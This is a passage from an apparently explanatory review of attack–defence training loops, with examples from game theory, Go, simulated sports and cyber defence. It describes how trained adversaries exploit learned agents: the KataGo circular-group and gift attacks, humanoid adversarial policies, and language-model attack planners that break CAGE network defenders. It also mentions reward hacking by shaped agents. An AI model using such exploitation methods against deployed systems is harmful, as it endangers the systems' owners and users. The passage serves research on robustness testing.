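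The upper bound is the defender's loss when the attacker plays its best response to the defender's current mixture. The defender can keep its loss from exceeding that level by playing this mixture. The lower bound is the defender's loss when it plays its best response to the attacker's mixture. The game is solved when the two bounds meet, but McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping earlier, once the difference falls below a chosen tolerance.

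The two-site game is so small that every choice ends up in the collections, but in a larger game most choices may never be needed. In one version of the robot problem, the adversary had 328 options, and double oracle finished in 47 iterations and 8.4 seconds, while solving the full game directly took 104.2 seconds. In the room that McMahan and colleagues use as an illustration, four of the 32 sensor placements made up 99% of the adversary's equilibrium mixture.

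Double oracle is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium if the game has finitely many strategies and the best responses are exact. It can add only finitely many policies, so it must eventually stop. When it does, neither side can improve on its mixture with any strategy in the full game, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

The guarantee sets no useful limit on the number of steps. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that double oracle can need exponentially many iterations in games where players act over time on partial information, regardless of how the algorithm breaks ties. Network defence is a game of this kind. Exact best responses are also infeasible to compute, so Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, train approximate ones.

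### When training only approximates the best response

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapt double oracle to such games. They use reinforcement learning in place of the exact best response and get the small game's results from simulated episodes. The researcher can also replace the small game's equilibrium with another mixture, which is useful early on, when the saved policies are a poor sample of what the opponent could do. At step 1 in the two-site game, the attacker's collection contains only attacks on A, so a defender trained against its equilibrium learns nothing about B. One remedy, from Lanctot and colleagues, is to give every saved policy at least a small share of the mixture. This helps once there are several policies, but it can't supply an attack that nobody has found yet.

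According to Bighashdel and colleagues, the version that trains against the equilibrium mixture still converges in a finite game if training always has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists. But this guarantee assumes that the loop runs for long enough, and a real run has to stop. When it does, the researcher knows that training found no better policy, but one may still exist.

Suppose attacking B takes a long series of moves that the attacker never completes within its training budget. The loop then stops at step 1 with a defender that always guards A and a recorded loss of zero, although the defender's true worst-case loss is 1. Bighashdel and colleagues call a result like this a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, because the search with the available computing power failed to rule out an equilibrium.

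The defender's exploitability can be bounded even when training is approximate. Suppose attacker training always comes within δₐ of the best possible attack and defender training within δ_d of the best possible defence, and let w be the value of the small game when the loop stops. No attacker can push the defender's loss above w + δₐ, and the true equilibrium value v is at least w − δ_d. The defender's exploitability is therefore at most δₐ + δ_d, but training a neural network doesn't reveal either number.

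Errors in the simulated results matter too. If every entry in the small game is accurate to within τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by switching from the computed equilibrium to another saved policy. Suppose the simulator put the loss from an attack on an unguarded B at 1.2 instead of 1. The computed equilibrium would guard A with probability 0.714, and its true worst-case loss would be 0.857. Its exploitability would therefore be 0.107, well below the bound of 0.4. Lanier and colleagues weighted each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses the policy concerned, which made the bounds four to six times tighter on three artificial games. But these bounds cover only policies already in the collections, so they don't limit the loss from an attack that training missed.

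### When alternating training destabilises the defender

Even when the rounds cycle, the two-site defender has a workable policy after each one. But in robust control, alternating training can leave a controller that no longer works at all. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues popularised in 2017, trains a controller while an attacker applies disturbances, so that the controller can cope with differences between the simulator and the real machine.

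Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined the method on about the simplest system possible. Its state is a single number, the distance from a target, which grows 2.7-fold at every step if nobody intervenes. The controller and the attacker each push in proportion to that distance, with strengths K and L, so that

next distance = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) × current distance.

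The distance shrinks towards zero if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. A controller with K = −4.6 gives a multiplier of 0.63 when there is no attacker. But when Zhang and colleagues froze that controller and trained an attacker against it, L kept rising until the multiplier passed 1 and the system became unstable. The attacker's problem had no best solution, so training could not converge on one.

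Starting with a controller that could withstand any attacker didn't guarantee stability either. With K = −6.6, the attacker settled at L = −2.56 and the system stayed stable. But further training of the controller against this attacker, now frozen, made the system unstable.

This happens because the cost formula penalises the attacker for its effort, and in a zero-sum game that penalty counts as a gain for the controller. A frozen attacker pushes harder as the distance grows, so the controller can improve its score by letting the distance grow. The frozen attacker can't learn to reduce its effort in response, as an attacker still in training would.

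Zhang and colleagues proved that training converges if it starts with a controller that can withstand the worst disturbance and makes one small update to the controller after each full attacker phase. This differs from retraining the defender until it beats a frozen attacker, and long defender phases were a source of instability in this system.

Another remedy is to start with a weakened attacker. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful attack is easier to learn than a stable controller, and that too strong an attacker can make the final controller less robust. Shahid and colleagues' server simulation had the opposite problem, an attacker too weak for the defender to learn anything from.

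Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, began with an attacker that acted at random and gradually made it more purposeful, provided the controller's performance stayed above a threshold. They then froze each finished controller and trained a new attacker against it. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, the gradual method scored 203 on average over ten random seeds, ordinary alternating training scored 47, and training without an attacker scored 188. Alternating training did unusually badly in this task because the task gives few rewards, so an attacker can easily prevent learning. In the other three tasks for which they plot this test, alternating training did about as well as training without an attacker.

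Across 15 tasks, the gradual method improved robustness to changes in conditions such as mass and friction by 48.7% over training without an attacker, compared with 10.1% for ordinary alternating training. Weakening the attacker by limiting its force instead of its skill reduced robustness by 3.3%.

### Flat scores in coevolution

Researchers who evolve competing populations of programs had trouble interpreting flat scores well before deep reinforcement learning. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) distinguishes a player's perceived performance, which depends on its current opponents, from its performance on an external measure. In a contest where each side submits a number and the larger one wins, both sides could rise from around 10 to around 100 at the same pace and each would still win half the time. The win rate would also stay flat if both sides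 got worse together.

Evolutionary researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. Pahwa and colleagues saw the same pattern in their code-review experiment.

The score can also stay flat while the policies cycle. If both sites in the guarding game were worth 2, every attacker phase would end with a loss of 2 and every defender phase with a loss of 0. Both curves would be flat even though both policies changed in every round. According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), evolving populations normally fall into such cycles, in which each side keeps improving against its current opponents by rediscovering old strategies.

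Coevolution researchers also use tests to tell progress from cycling. Playing each generation against earlier opponents shows whether it has kept its old abilities. A "master tournament" adds later opponents and is equivalent to a cross-round table. A harder test uses opponents from a separate run of the whole experiment, because neither side has been able to adapt to them. For an attack–defence curriculum, that would mean testing the final defender against attackers from a second curriculum run with different random seeds.

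Sometimes the score is flat because one population has become so superior that every contest has the same result and neither side can learn from competing. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes this as a loss of gradient.

### Five readings of a plateau

A flat score in an attack–defence curriculum has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

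The two sides may be cycling. A cross-round table will show this if an early attacker loses to one defender but beats a later one. This check takes the least compute because it uses saved policies and needs no further training. The table should include consecutive rounds. In the two-site game, a researcher who saved only the even-numbered rounds would find the defender guarding A every time and conclude that it had settled.

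A plateau may mean that the score has reached its ceiling. A defender that stops every attack in the test can't score any higher, even if it keeps improving. A harder test, or a measure with a wider range, can show whether successive defenders still differ. Tseng and colleagues' Go defender, for example, still showed improvement when it played with very little search.

The attacker may be stuck and need a different starting point or a larger budget to find the next weakness, as some of the attackers in Go did. Researchers can check this by testing the defender against several new attackers, giving them more training than the attackers in the loop had. If one of them does much better than the plateau, the attackers in the loop were stuck. Even if none does, the defender may still have a weakness that is harder to find.

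If the rounds have come close to an equilibrium, neither side can gain much by changing its policy, which can be tested by training new policies for both. As in double oracle, a new attacker trained against the defender's final mixture estimates the upper bound on v, and a new defender trained against the attacker's final mixture estimates the lower bound. A wide gap between these estimates rules out an equilibrium, while a narrow gap supports one but doesn't prove it, because imperfect training makes the gap look smaller than it is. Testing only with new attackers would show that a defender that always guards A has a worst-case loss of 1, but not that a loss of 0.75 is possible. Training a new defender as well helps detect that room for improvement.

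Finally, the defender may have reached its capacity limit, the best worst-case result that any policy with its architecture and running budget can achieve. Suppose the defender's network can't randomise, so it must make the same choice every time. Its best option is to always guard A, with a worst-case loss of 1, and more rounds won't reduce that to 0.75. The same plateau would appear if the network could represent a better defence but training never found it. Distinguishing these two cases requires separate experiments that vary the network and its running budget.

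## What have the rounds revealed in simulated sports and Go?

In simulated sports and in Go, players are rewarded essentially for winning, so designers have little chance to specify the wrong goal. When a trained attacker beats a strong player in one of these games, the cause is probably a gap in what the player learned.

### Winning without standing up

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids that had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for less than 3% as long. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker played the blocker, and the runner was the frozen defender. An ordinary blocker from the self-play training won 47% of episodes, while the attacker won 86%. The attacker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell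 over before the two had touched.

Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker in 99% of episodes, so the attacker's method worked only on a runner that could see it. Blinding also made the runner worse at the ordinary game, where the normal blocker now won 78% of the time.

The attacker had found particular postures that made this runner fall. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp were just as unlike a normal opponent but won less than 1% of episodes.

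The attack was less effective in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three defenders fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the attacker won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest the reason is that the defender observes fewer joint positions that the attacker can manipulate (15 numbers instead of 24), although a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple.

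Retraining the runner cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play well against the ordinary blocker. One retrained against both did better, but the ordinary blocker won 57% of the time, up from just under half before retraining.

New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. They could also beat the original runner, so this second weakness had probably been there from the start. Retraining did make a difference that the win rate alone would not show. Confusing the runner from a distance no longer worked, so the attacker had to make contact.

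### More rounds and more opponents

A later project in the same game ran many more rounds, with phases that grew exponentially longer. The attackers found several new ways to win, including knocking the runner down with a hand and doing the splits. Longer phases didn't make the runner more robust. The scores stabilised with two opponents, but a runner that faced five attackers and an ordinary blocker generally lost. The saved policies also formed cycles in which each beat the next, but the evidence for cycling is weak because the lowest win rate in these cycles was only 54%.

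Czempin and Gleave thought the earlier retraining had failed because the defender had seen too few kinds of attacker. They tested this in 2022 with populations of opponents, in two games much simpler than the humanoid ones. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, only one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching.

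In the original version of Simple Push, attackers could not clearly beat a defender trained through self-play. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel that let the players send each other symbols, which had no effect on the game. Attackers learned to exploit the defender when they had 50 or more symbols to choose from, but not when they had ten. The channel became a weakness because self-play hadn't taught the defender to ignore it.

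Training against a population helped in both games. In Simple Push, the population-trained defender did about as well against a new attacker as a self-play defender did against its usual training partner, as long as the new attacker had trained no longer than the defender. An attacker with twice as much training did slightly better than the defender.

In Laser Tag, attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million time steps to outperform a self-play defender that had trained for 25 million. The near-doubling from a population of 80 took about 80 times as much computing, and attackers that trained for long enough still won on average. Attackers that kept training against self-play defenders got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play defenders looked better than the population-trained ones at the end. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable attacker training.

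Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on who the attacker is. Czempin and Gleave point out that a defender's owner can often limit how many times outsiders may play against it, so doubling the training an attacker needs becomes more of an obstacle. They don't expect this to stop a well-funded state. Their results also give little indication of how many opponents a humanoid game would need.

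The kind of opponent also affects what a defender learns. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, built a game in which four defenders hold one end of a ten-lane board against waves of units sent by an attacker. The attacker uses a limited supply of energy to design the units, choosing their health, speed, range and other traits. It also decides when and in which lane each unit appears, but it doesn't steer them. The defenders lose if a unit gets past them or any defender dies. Both sides trained at the same time for 500 episodes, and Hill averaged the results over 100 runs.

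The attacker learned to put a tough unit in front of a more damaging one (98% of episodes) and to attack both edges of the board together (94%). The defenders learned to spread out across the lanes and to gather in one lane against a single threat. They survived 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides acted at random.

Hill also trained defenders against an attacker that always acted at random. These defenders survived for 216 steps against it, but they spread out in only 13% of episodes, compared with 93% for defenders trained against a learning attacker. The random attacker was so weak that they could do well without teamwork, so their longer survival doesn't show that they were better defenders. Hill didn't test them against the learned attacker.

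Survival times in the main experiment rose overall but dipped repeatedly. Hill attributes the dips to the attacker finding new strategies, and argues that this contest keeps the defenders from forgetting old skills, since the attacker can return to any strategy they neglect. The same dips could appear if the defenders kept forgetting and relearning. A cross-round table would help to separate the two explanations, but Hill's experiments don't include one, or a test with fresh attackers.

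### How a circular group fools a Go program

The most thorough test of the rounds is in Go, where the defender started out far stronger at its game than the humanoids had been at theirs. Players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe for the rest of the game, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

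The attack on the Go program KataGo begins with a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that gradually join into a closed ring, while the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which has few empty points left, but it plays elsewhere as though the ring were safe. The attacker then captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to win.

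Human players can easily prevent this. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring virtually every time. The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs, yet its original version won 97% of games against a June 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps before each move. Each step adds one position to the program's analysis, and about 64 steps are enough for superhuman play.

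KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation for why the network misjudges groups that form a loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players often use the rule that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for loops because stones that look cut off near the eye may still be connected around the loop. Loops are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network learned patterns that suit ordinary groups and wrongly applies them to loops. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake by default.

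KataGo's weakness is therefore a brittle shortcut rather than reward hacking, since its reward was for winning and it loses these games. Rings came up too rarely in its games against itself for the mistake to reduce its reward much.

### Repairs by hand

Wu had begun a slower version of the rounds before Tseng and colleagues automated them. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions containing circular groups, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues retrained that attacker, it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

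Researchers also found an attack that didn't involve a ring. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how KataGo inexplicably lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the circular attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another circular attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring. Its training took 293 GPU-days on top of the training it inherited from an earlier attacker, and it won 56% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

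### Nine automated rounds

In the nine-round experiment, each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest frozen attacker, rather than waiting for people to collect positions. Tseng and colleagues stopped each defence phase when the win rate levelled off. The defenders needed at least 16 search steps to reliably beat the attackers they had met. At 256 steps they won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker but rarely reached 100%, even though these attackers were terrible at ordinary Go.

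The ninth attacker was used to test the final defender, and no defender had trained against it. The attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 search steps. Its training, counting every attacker in its line since the original, took 26% as much computing power as the defender's. The last attack phase alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the defender's total, so someone who already had the eighth attacker could have exploited the final defender with fairly little computing power.

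The table compares this with the other attacks that Tseng and colleagues measured. The last column gives the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defender's.

| Defender | Attacker | Search steps | Attacker wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repairs | Original circular attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger circular attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
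| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds, January 2024 | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 search steps, the original attacker won nearly every game against the unrepaired program, while the ninth attacker won 59% against the final defender. But the final defender was also weaker at ordinary Go. The unrepaired version beat it in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 steps. Tseng and colleagues simplified KataGo's self-play settings for the experiment, which may account for part of this decline.

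The defenders did not learn how to stop rings in general. All nine attackers built rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A human who can stop one version can almost certainly stop them all. Each new defender could handle the variations it had met, but the next attacker found another one.

### Attackers that got stuck

The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat. Their training never got past defenders using 32, 16 and 16 search steps respectively. If the experiment had stopped after the eighth round, it would have produced a final defender that its own attacker could rarely beat at any serious level of play.

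That would have been misleading, because the ninth attacker beat every earlier defender, including those three, even at 4,096 search steps. The weaknesses had been there all along, but earlier attackers hadn't found a good way to exploit them.

Small training budgets partly explain why some attackers got stuck. The sixth and eighth attackers trained for about 300 GPU-days each, less than a third of the ninth's total. But the fifth had 862 GPU-days and still got stuck. Tseng and colleagues think the stuck attackers may have kept refining the first approach that worked a little. They can't rule out that these defenders took longer to break, even if they had just as many weaknesses.

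The results from the two fresh attackers were misleading in a different way. The attacker in the table started from an early checkpoint of the original attacker. The second started from the finished original attacker and learned a strategy that opens by passing for several turns. It won 91% of games when the defender used 512 search steps, but only 5% at 4,096 steps. Both attackers had stopped improving, so a researcher with only these two results might have concluded that the defender was safe as long as it searched deeply enough.

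The ninth attacker's 42% at 65,536 steps rules that out. That attacker had also never trained against a defender using more than 512 steps, so the difference lay in the strategy it had found, perhaps because it trained for longer or started from a different point. In this case the fresh attackers exposed a weakness with less training, but the loop's own last attacker exposed the more serious one, so a test with only one kind would have missed something.

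### Changing the network

Other strong Go programs had the same weakness, which suggested a shared cause. Nearly all of them use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. A ring of stones can stretch across half the board, so such a network might process each part separately and fail to detect that the ends meet.

Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a program with a transformer, a network that can relate any part of the board to any other from the first layer. They trained it only on games it had played against itself, so it couldn't inherit the error by copying a convolutional program. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 search steps. It won two of three games against professionals.

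The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 search steps, even though it had never trained against a transformer and can barely play Go. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 steps. This attack took a lot of compute compared with the others. The attacker's total training used more than four times as much compute as the defender's, although the retraining alone used less.

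The result makes convolution an unlikely cause of the weakness, though Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They now suspect self-play. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself, with the same blind spots, is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

Mixing the two network types has given more encouraging results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million games between strong human players. They tested it on 24 games already played by the original circular attacker. The estimated rate of successful attacks was 70% for a purely convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one, which also made smaller errors in recognising circular groups.

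But KataGo's repaired versions had also done well against old attacks, and these 24 games didn't test the mixed network against an attacker trained to beat it. The human training games may matter too, because they remove the reliance on self-play, which Tseng and colleagues suspect contributes to the vulnerability.

KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Stronger general play is only weak evidence that KataGo now handles rings correctly, because it was already superhuman when the original attack beat it.

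### Would more attacks be enough?

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any one fixed attack took little compute in all their experiments. The obstacle is the amount of compute needed to find the attacks.

Over the nine rounds, an attack phase took 568 GPU-days on average and a defence phase about 31, an 18-fold difference. At those rates, training a hundred more attackers would take roughly 57,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,511 used for KataGo's entire training up to May 2024, while the hundred defence phases would take only about 3,100. Tseng and colleagues therefore want faster ways of generating varied attacks. They also suggest methods such as policy-space response oracles, which might discover circular attacks during ordinary training, and defenders that keep learning while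 an attacker tries to exploit them.

Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be. Wu is less hopeful about this, even though adding examples has worked well for him. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But fights between groups can combine different numbers of empty points, eyes of different sizes and three or four groups at once, and each combination can occur on a ring. Wu expects that KataGo will always misjudge some of them, and he regards the underlying problem as unsolved.

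The disagreement is about how far each new example generalises. A short list of attacks would be enough to teach a person, who understands the rest after seeing a few rings. If a network needs examples of nearly every combination, no practical number of rounds will cover them. The nine rounds suggest that networks do need that many examples, since the ninth attacker was still winning with a variation on the first attack. They are weaker evidence about what a more varied collection of attacks could do, because every attacker descended from the same one.

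## What have they revealed in simulated computer networks?

The reward in a network simulator is a list of penalties that someone had to choose, whereas Go rewards a player for winning. The defender also sees only part of what the attacker is doing. A trained attacker can therefore expose a bad reward as well as a gap in the defender's experience. Most published tests stop after one attacker phase, so there is much more evidence that learned defenders fail than about how repeated rounds affect them.

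### The CAGE challenges and their scripted attackers

The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership, runs the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges in the simulator CybORG. Much of the research uses the second challenge, CAGE 2, whose office network MiniCAGE reimplements. The attacker starts on one of five staff computers and must go through the three company servers to reach the critical server.

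On each turn the simulator reports new connections and suspicious processes. An ordinary break-in raises an alert 95% of the time. The defender can remove malicious programs, restore a machine, examine a machine's files, set up a decoy service that raises an alert if the attacker tries to break into it, or do nothing. Counting each choice of machine and type of decoy separately, there are 145 actions. The defender loses points when it restores a machine, while the attacker holds machines, and when the attacker disrupts the critical server.

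Most CAGE 2 defenders trained against the same two scripts that MiniCAGE uses, the direct attacker B-line and the more thorough Meander. The winning entry, from Cardiff University, had a separate policy for each script and a "fingerprinting" function that recognised which one was attacking. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, removed this function and trained a single policy against an even mixture of the two scripts. It scored −16.9 against B-line and −14.7 against Meander, close to the original's −16.6 and −13.8. But both versions were highly exploitable when Palmer and colleagues trained attackers against them.

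Fingerprinting is an unusually clear example of a brittle shortcut, because it depends on there being exactly two opponents. Removing it wasn't enough, because the single policy could still specialise in two predictable attackers. Hammar and Stadler's defender had the same fault, as it learned to reinforce whatever its scripted attacker would hit next. McFadden and colleagues improved a defender's worst score by adding a second scripted attacker to its training, but two scripts are still a very small sample of what an attacker could do.

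CAGE 4 is larger and divides the work among five defenders, each responsible for its own part of a military network. New attackers can appear during an episode when a simulated user opens a phishing email. CyberWheel, another simulator, has one defender, and its attacker's moves follow a public catalogue of real attack techniques. Both simulators come with scripted attackers.

### One trained attacker against five finished defenders

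In 2026, Masukawa and colleagues tested four CAGE 4 defenders and one CyberWheel defender with an attacker built from language models. One model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that plays the whole episode. Only the planner learns, and its reward goes up when the log shows that the attack gained control of machines or disrupted services, and down when attempts failed. They trained a separate planner against each defender and never retrained the defenders.

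The table gives the defenders' average scores. The "ordinary" attacker is a neural network that learned by standard reinforcement learning and chose its actions one at a time.

| Defender | Default script | Ordinary learned attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner | Fall from script to trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, graph network | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 | 930% |
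| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL3) | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 | 541% |
| CAGE 4, hierarchical (HMARL4) | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 | 138% |
| CAGE 4, independent learners | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel, single defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 | 99% |

The average fall in score in CAGE 4 was 628%, meaning that penalties grew to a little over seven times their original size. Scores there can fall by more than 100% because they are totals of penalties, which have no lower limit. The graph-network defender's score fell by about 930%, from −202 to −2,084. In CyberWheel the defender starts with a positive score, so a 100% fall would leave it at zero. The trained planner reduced it by just over 99%.

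These percentages depend heavily on where each defender started. HMARL4 lost 1,301 points and HMARL3 only 717, but HMARL3's percentage loss is almost four times as large because it started with a better score. Adding the penalties of all four CAGE 4 defenders together before calculating the change gives an increase of 376% instead of 628%, which is still very large.

The choice of attacker also made a big difference. The ordinary learned attacker increased the CAGE 4 penalties by only 36% on average, and it did less damage to HMARL4 than the default script did. A test using only that attacker might have led someone to conclude that HMARL4 was robust. In CyberWheel, though, the ordinary learned attacker did slightly better than the trained planner. The untrained planner increased the CAGE 4 penalties by 183% on average, so some of the damage came from having a language model write whole attack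 programs, even without training against the defender. That figure excludes programs that failed to run, while the trained planner's results include its failures.

The defenders seem to have failed because they relied on brittle shortcuts. Their own scores collapsed, so training against such attackers would have discouraged this behaviour. In CyberWheel, the planner learned to give up on machines after repeated failures, so it avoided decoys that the script kept attacking. The CyberWheel score reflects how well the decoys work, so the 99% fall mostly shows that they stopped working and is weaker evidence of how much damage the attacker did elsewhere. Similarly, Rice and colleagues found that restore orders can account for a large share of the points lost in CAGE 4, so an attacker that provokes many restores will lower the score even if it achieves little else.

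### Attackers with new abilities

An attacker may also gain abilities that didn't exist when the defender trained. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* adds two such abilities to CAGE 2. One floods a machine's services so that they stop responding, and the other is a stealthier break-in that raises an alert only 10% of the time. The main measure is attacker success, the share of turns on which the attacker disrupts the critical server.

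The researchers rewarded the attacker for completing successive stages of an attack, from the staff computers to the critical server. Even with no new abilities, this attacker disrupted the server on 66% of turns against the Cardiff defender, compared with 0% for both scripted attackers. An attacker trained on CAGE 2's own penalties lowered the defender's score but disrupted the server on only 3% of turns. A defender's reward score can therefore be a misleading measure of how well it protects the network, because an attacker can lower the score without disrupting the critical server.

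The second defender, KEEP, uses a graph neural network designed to handle different network layouts. It withstood the staged attacker until that attacker gained new abilities. The researchers then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripts.

| Attacker's new abilities | Success before retraining | KEEP's score before | Success after retraining | KEEP's score after |
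|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −42 | 0% | −36 |
| Flooding | 43% | −392 | 0% | −21 |
| Stealth | 71% | −758 | 8% | −55 |
| Both | 63% | −894 | 0% | −40 |

The retrained versions of KEEP performed slightly worse against the scripts than the original did. They scored between −17.8 and −24.9 against B-line, compared with −14.9 for the original, and between −18.8 and −21.7 against Meander, compared with −16.8.

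The Cardiff result is another brittle shortcut, since only the attacker's policy changed. KEEP's failure is harder to classify, because its training had never included an attacker that could avoid detection nine times out of ten, and a defender can reasonably rely on alerts that almost always work. The failure still loosely fits the definition of a brittle shortcut, because KEEP's policy stopped working when a regularity in the simulator disappeared, and the successful retraining shows that KEEP could learn a better policy. Neither defender showed any sign of reward hacking.

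The experiment had one attacker phase and one defender phase. Nobody trained a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, so the zeros in the fourth column apply only to an attacker KEEP had already practised against. The staged reward also steers the attacker towards a plan the researchers had in mind, making it less likely to find a different route.

### Twenty rounds and a payoff table

Palmer and colleagues ran the fullest set of repeated rounds in network defence. They used the double oracle algorithm with approximate best responses, so each new policy trained against the other side's current equilibrium mix of policies. The game was zero-sum, with the attacker's reward equal to the negative of the defender's.

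In ordinary double oracle, each side has one "oracle", the game theorists' term for a procedure that produces a best response. Palmer and colleagues allowed several, since it's hard to know in advance which training method will work best. In CAGE 2 the defender's two oracles were a modified version of the Cardiff program and a graph-network program by the company Cybermonic. Each produced a new defender at every step, and the researchers added all the new policies to the payoff table, a cross-round table whose cells hold the average reward over 100 episodes.

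Extending the table takes more computation as it grows. With four training methods on each side, the hundredth step would add more than 3,000 cells. At 100 episodes per cell, scoring the new policies would take over 300,000 episodes.

Training was also slow. A run of five million time steps took about a day, and defenders often improved sharply only after the first few million. Palmer and colleagues shortened most runs to 1.5 million steps by starting from policies they had already trained. They also added a shaping reward, which gives the learner more frequent feedback than the real reward does.

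A careless shaping reward can cause reward hacking. Palmer and colleagues mention simulated footballers that lost interest in scoring because they were earning points for passes. To avoid this, they used a form that Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Each situation s has a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and moving from s to s′ earns a bonus of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

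Palmer and colleagues set γ = 1, so the intermediate potentials cancel and the bonuses over an episode add up to the last potential minus the first. A policy therefore gains no net bonus by going back and forth between two situations. If every episode ends at the same potential, all policies receive the same total bonus from a given starting point, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best. For Φ, Palmer and colleagues used earlier policies' learned estimates of the reward to expect from each situation, weighted by those policies' shares in the current mixture.

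Shaping helped the defender more than the attacker. In ten short runs with each setting, defenders trained with shaping averaged −29.8, compared with −38.3 for those trained without it. The attackers' average rose only from 24.2 to 24.7 with shaping, which could easily be chance.

### A plateau that a fresh attacker broke

Neither side found a significantly better policy from the eleventh step to the twentieth. The defender's mixture of policies was losing 27.30 points per episode. Palmer and colleagues then trained an attacker from random weights for the full five million steps.

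| Test of the defender's mixture in CAGE 2 | Points lost per episode |
|---|---|
| Existing attackers, at the plateau | 27.30 |
| Fresh attacker | 93.05 |
| Equilibrium after adding the fresh attacker to the table | 29.75 |
| Two more full-length attackers | 28.6 and 29.5 |

The fresh attacker gained 65.75 points over the existing ones, so the mixture had been far more exploitable than the flat scores suggested. The attackers in the loop had stopped finding better attacks, but it isn't clear whether this was because of their starting point or their shorter training, since the fresh attacker differed in both. The starting point probably mattered, because attackers that began from the same pre-trained policy later scored only about 24 or 25, less than the attackers already in the table.

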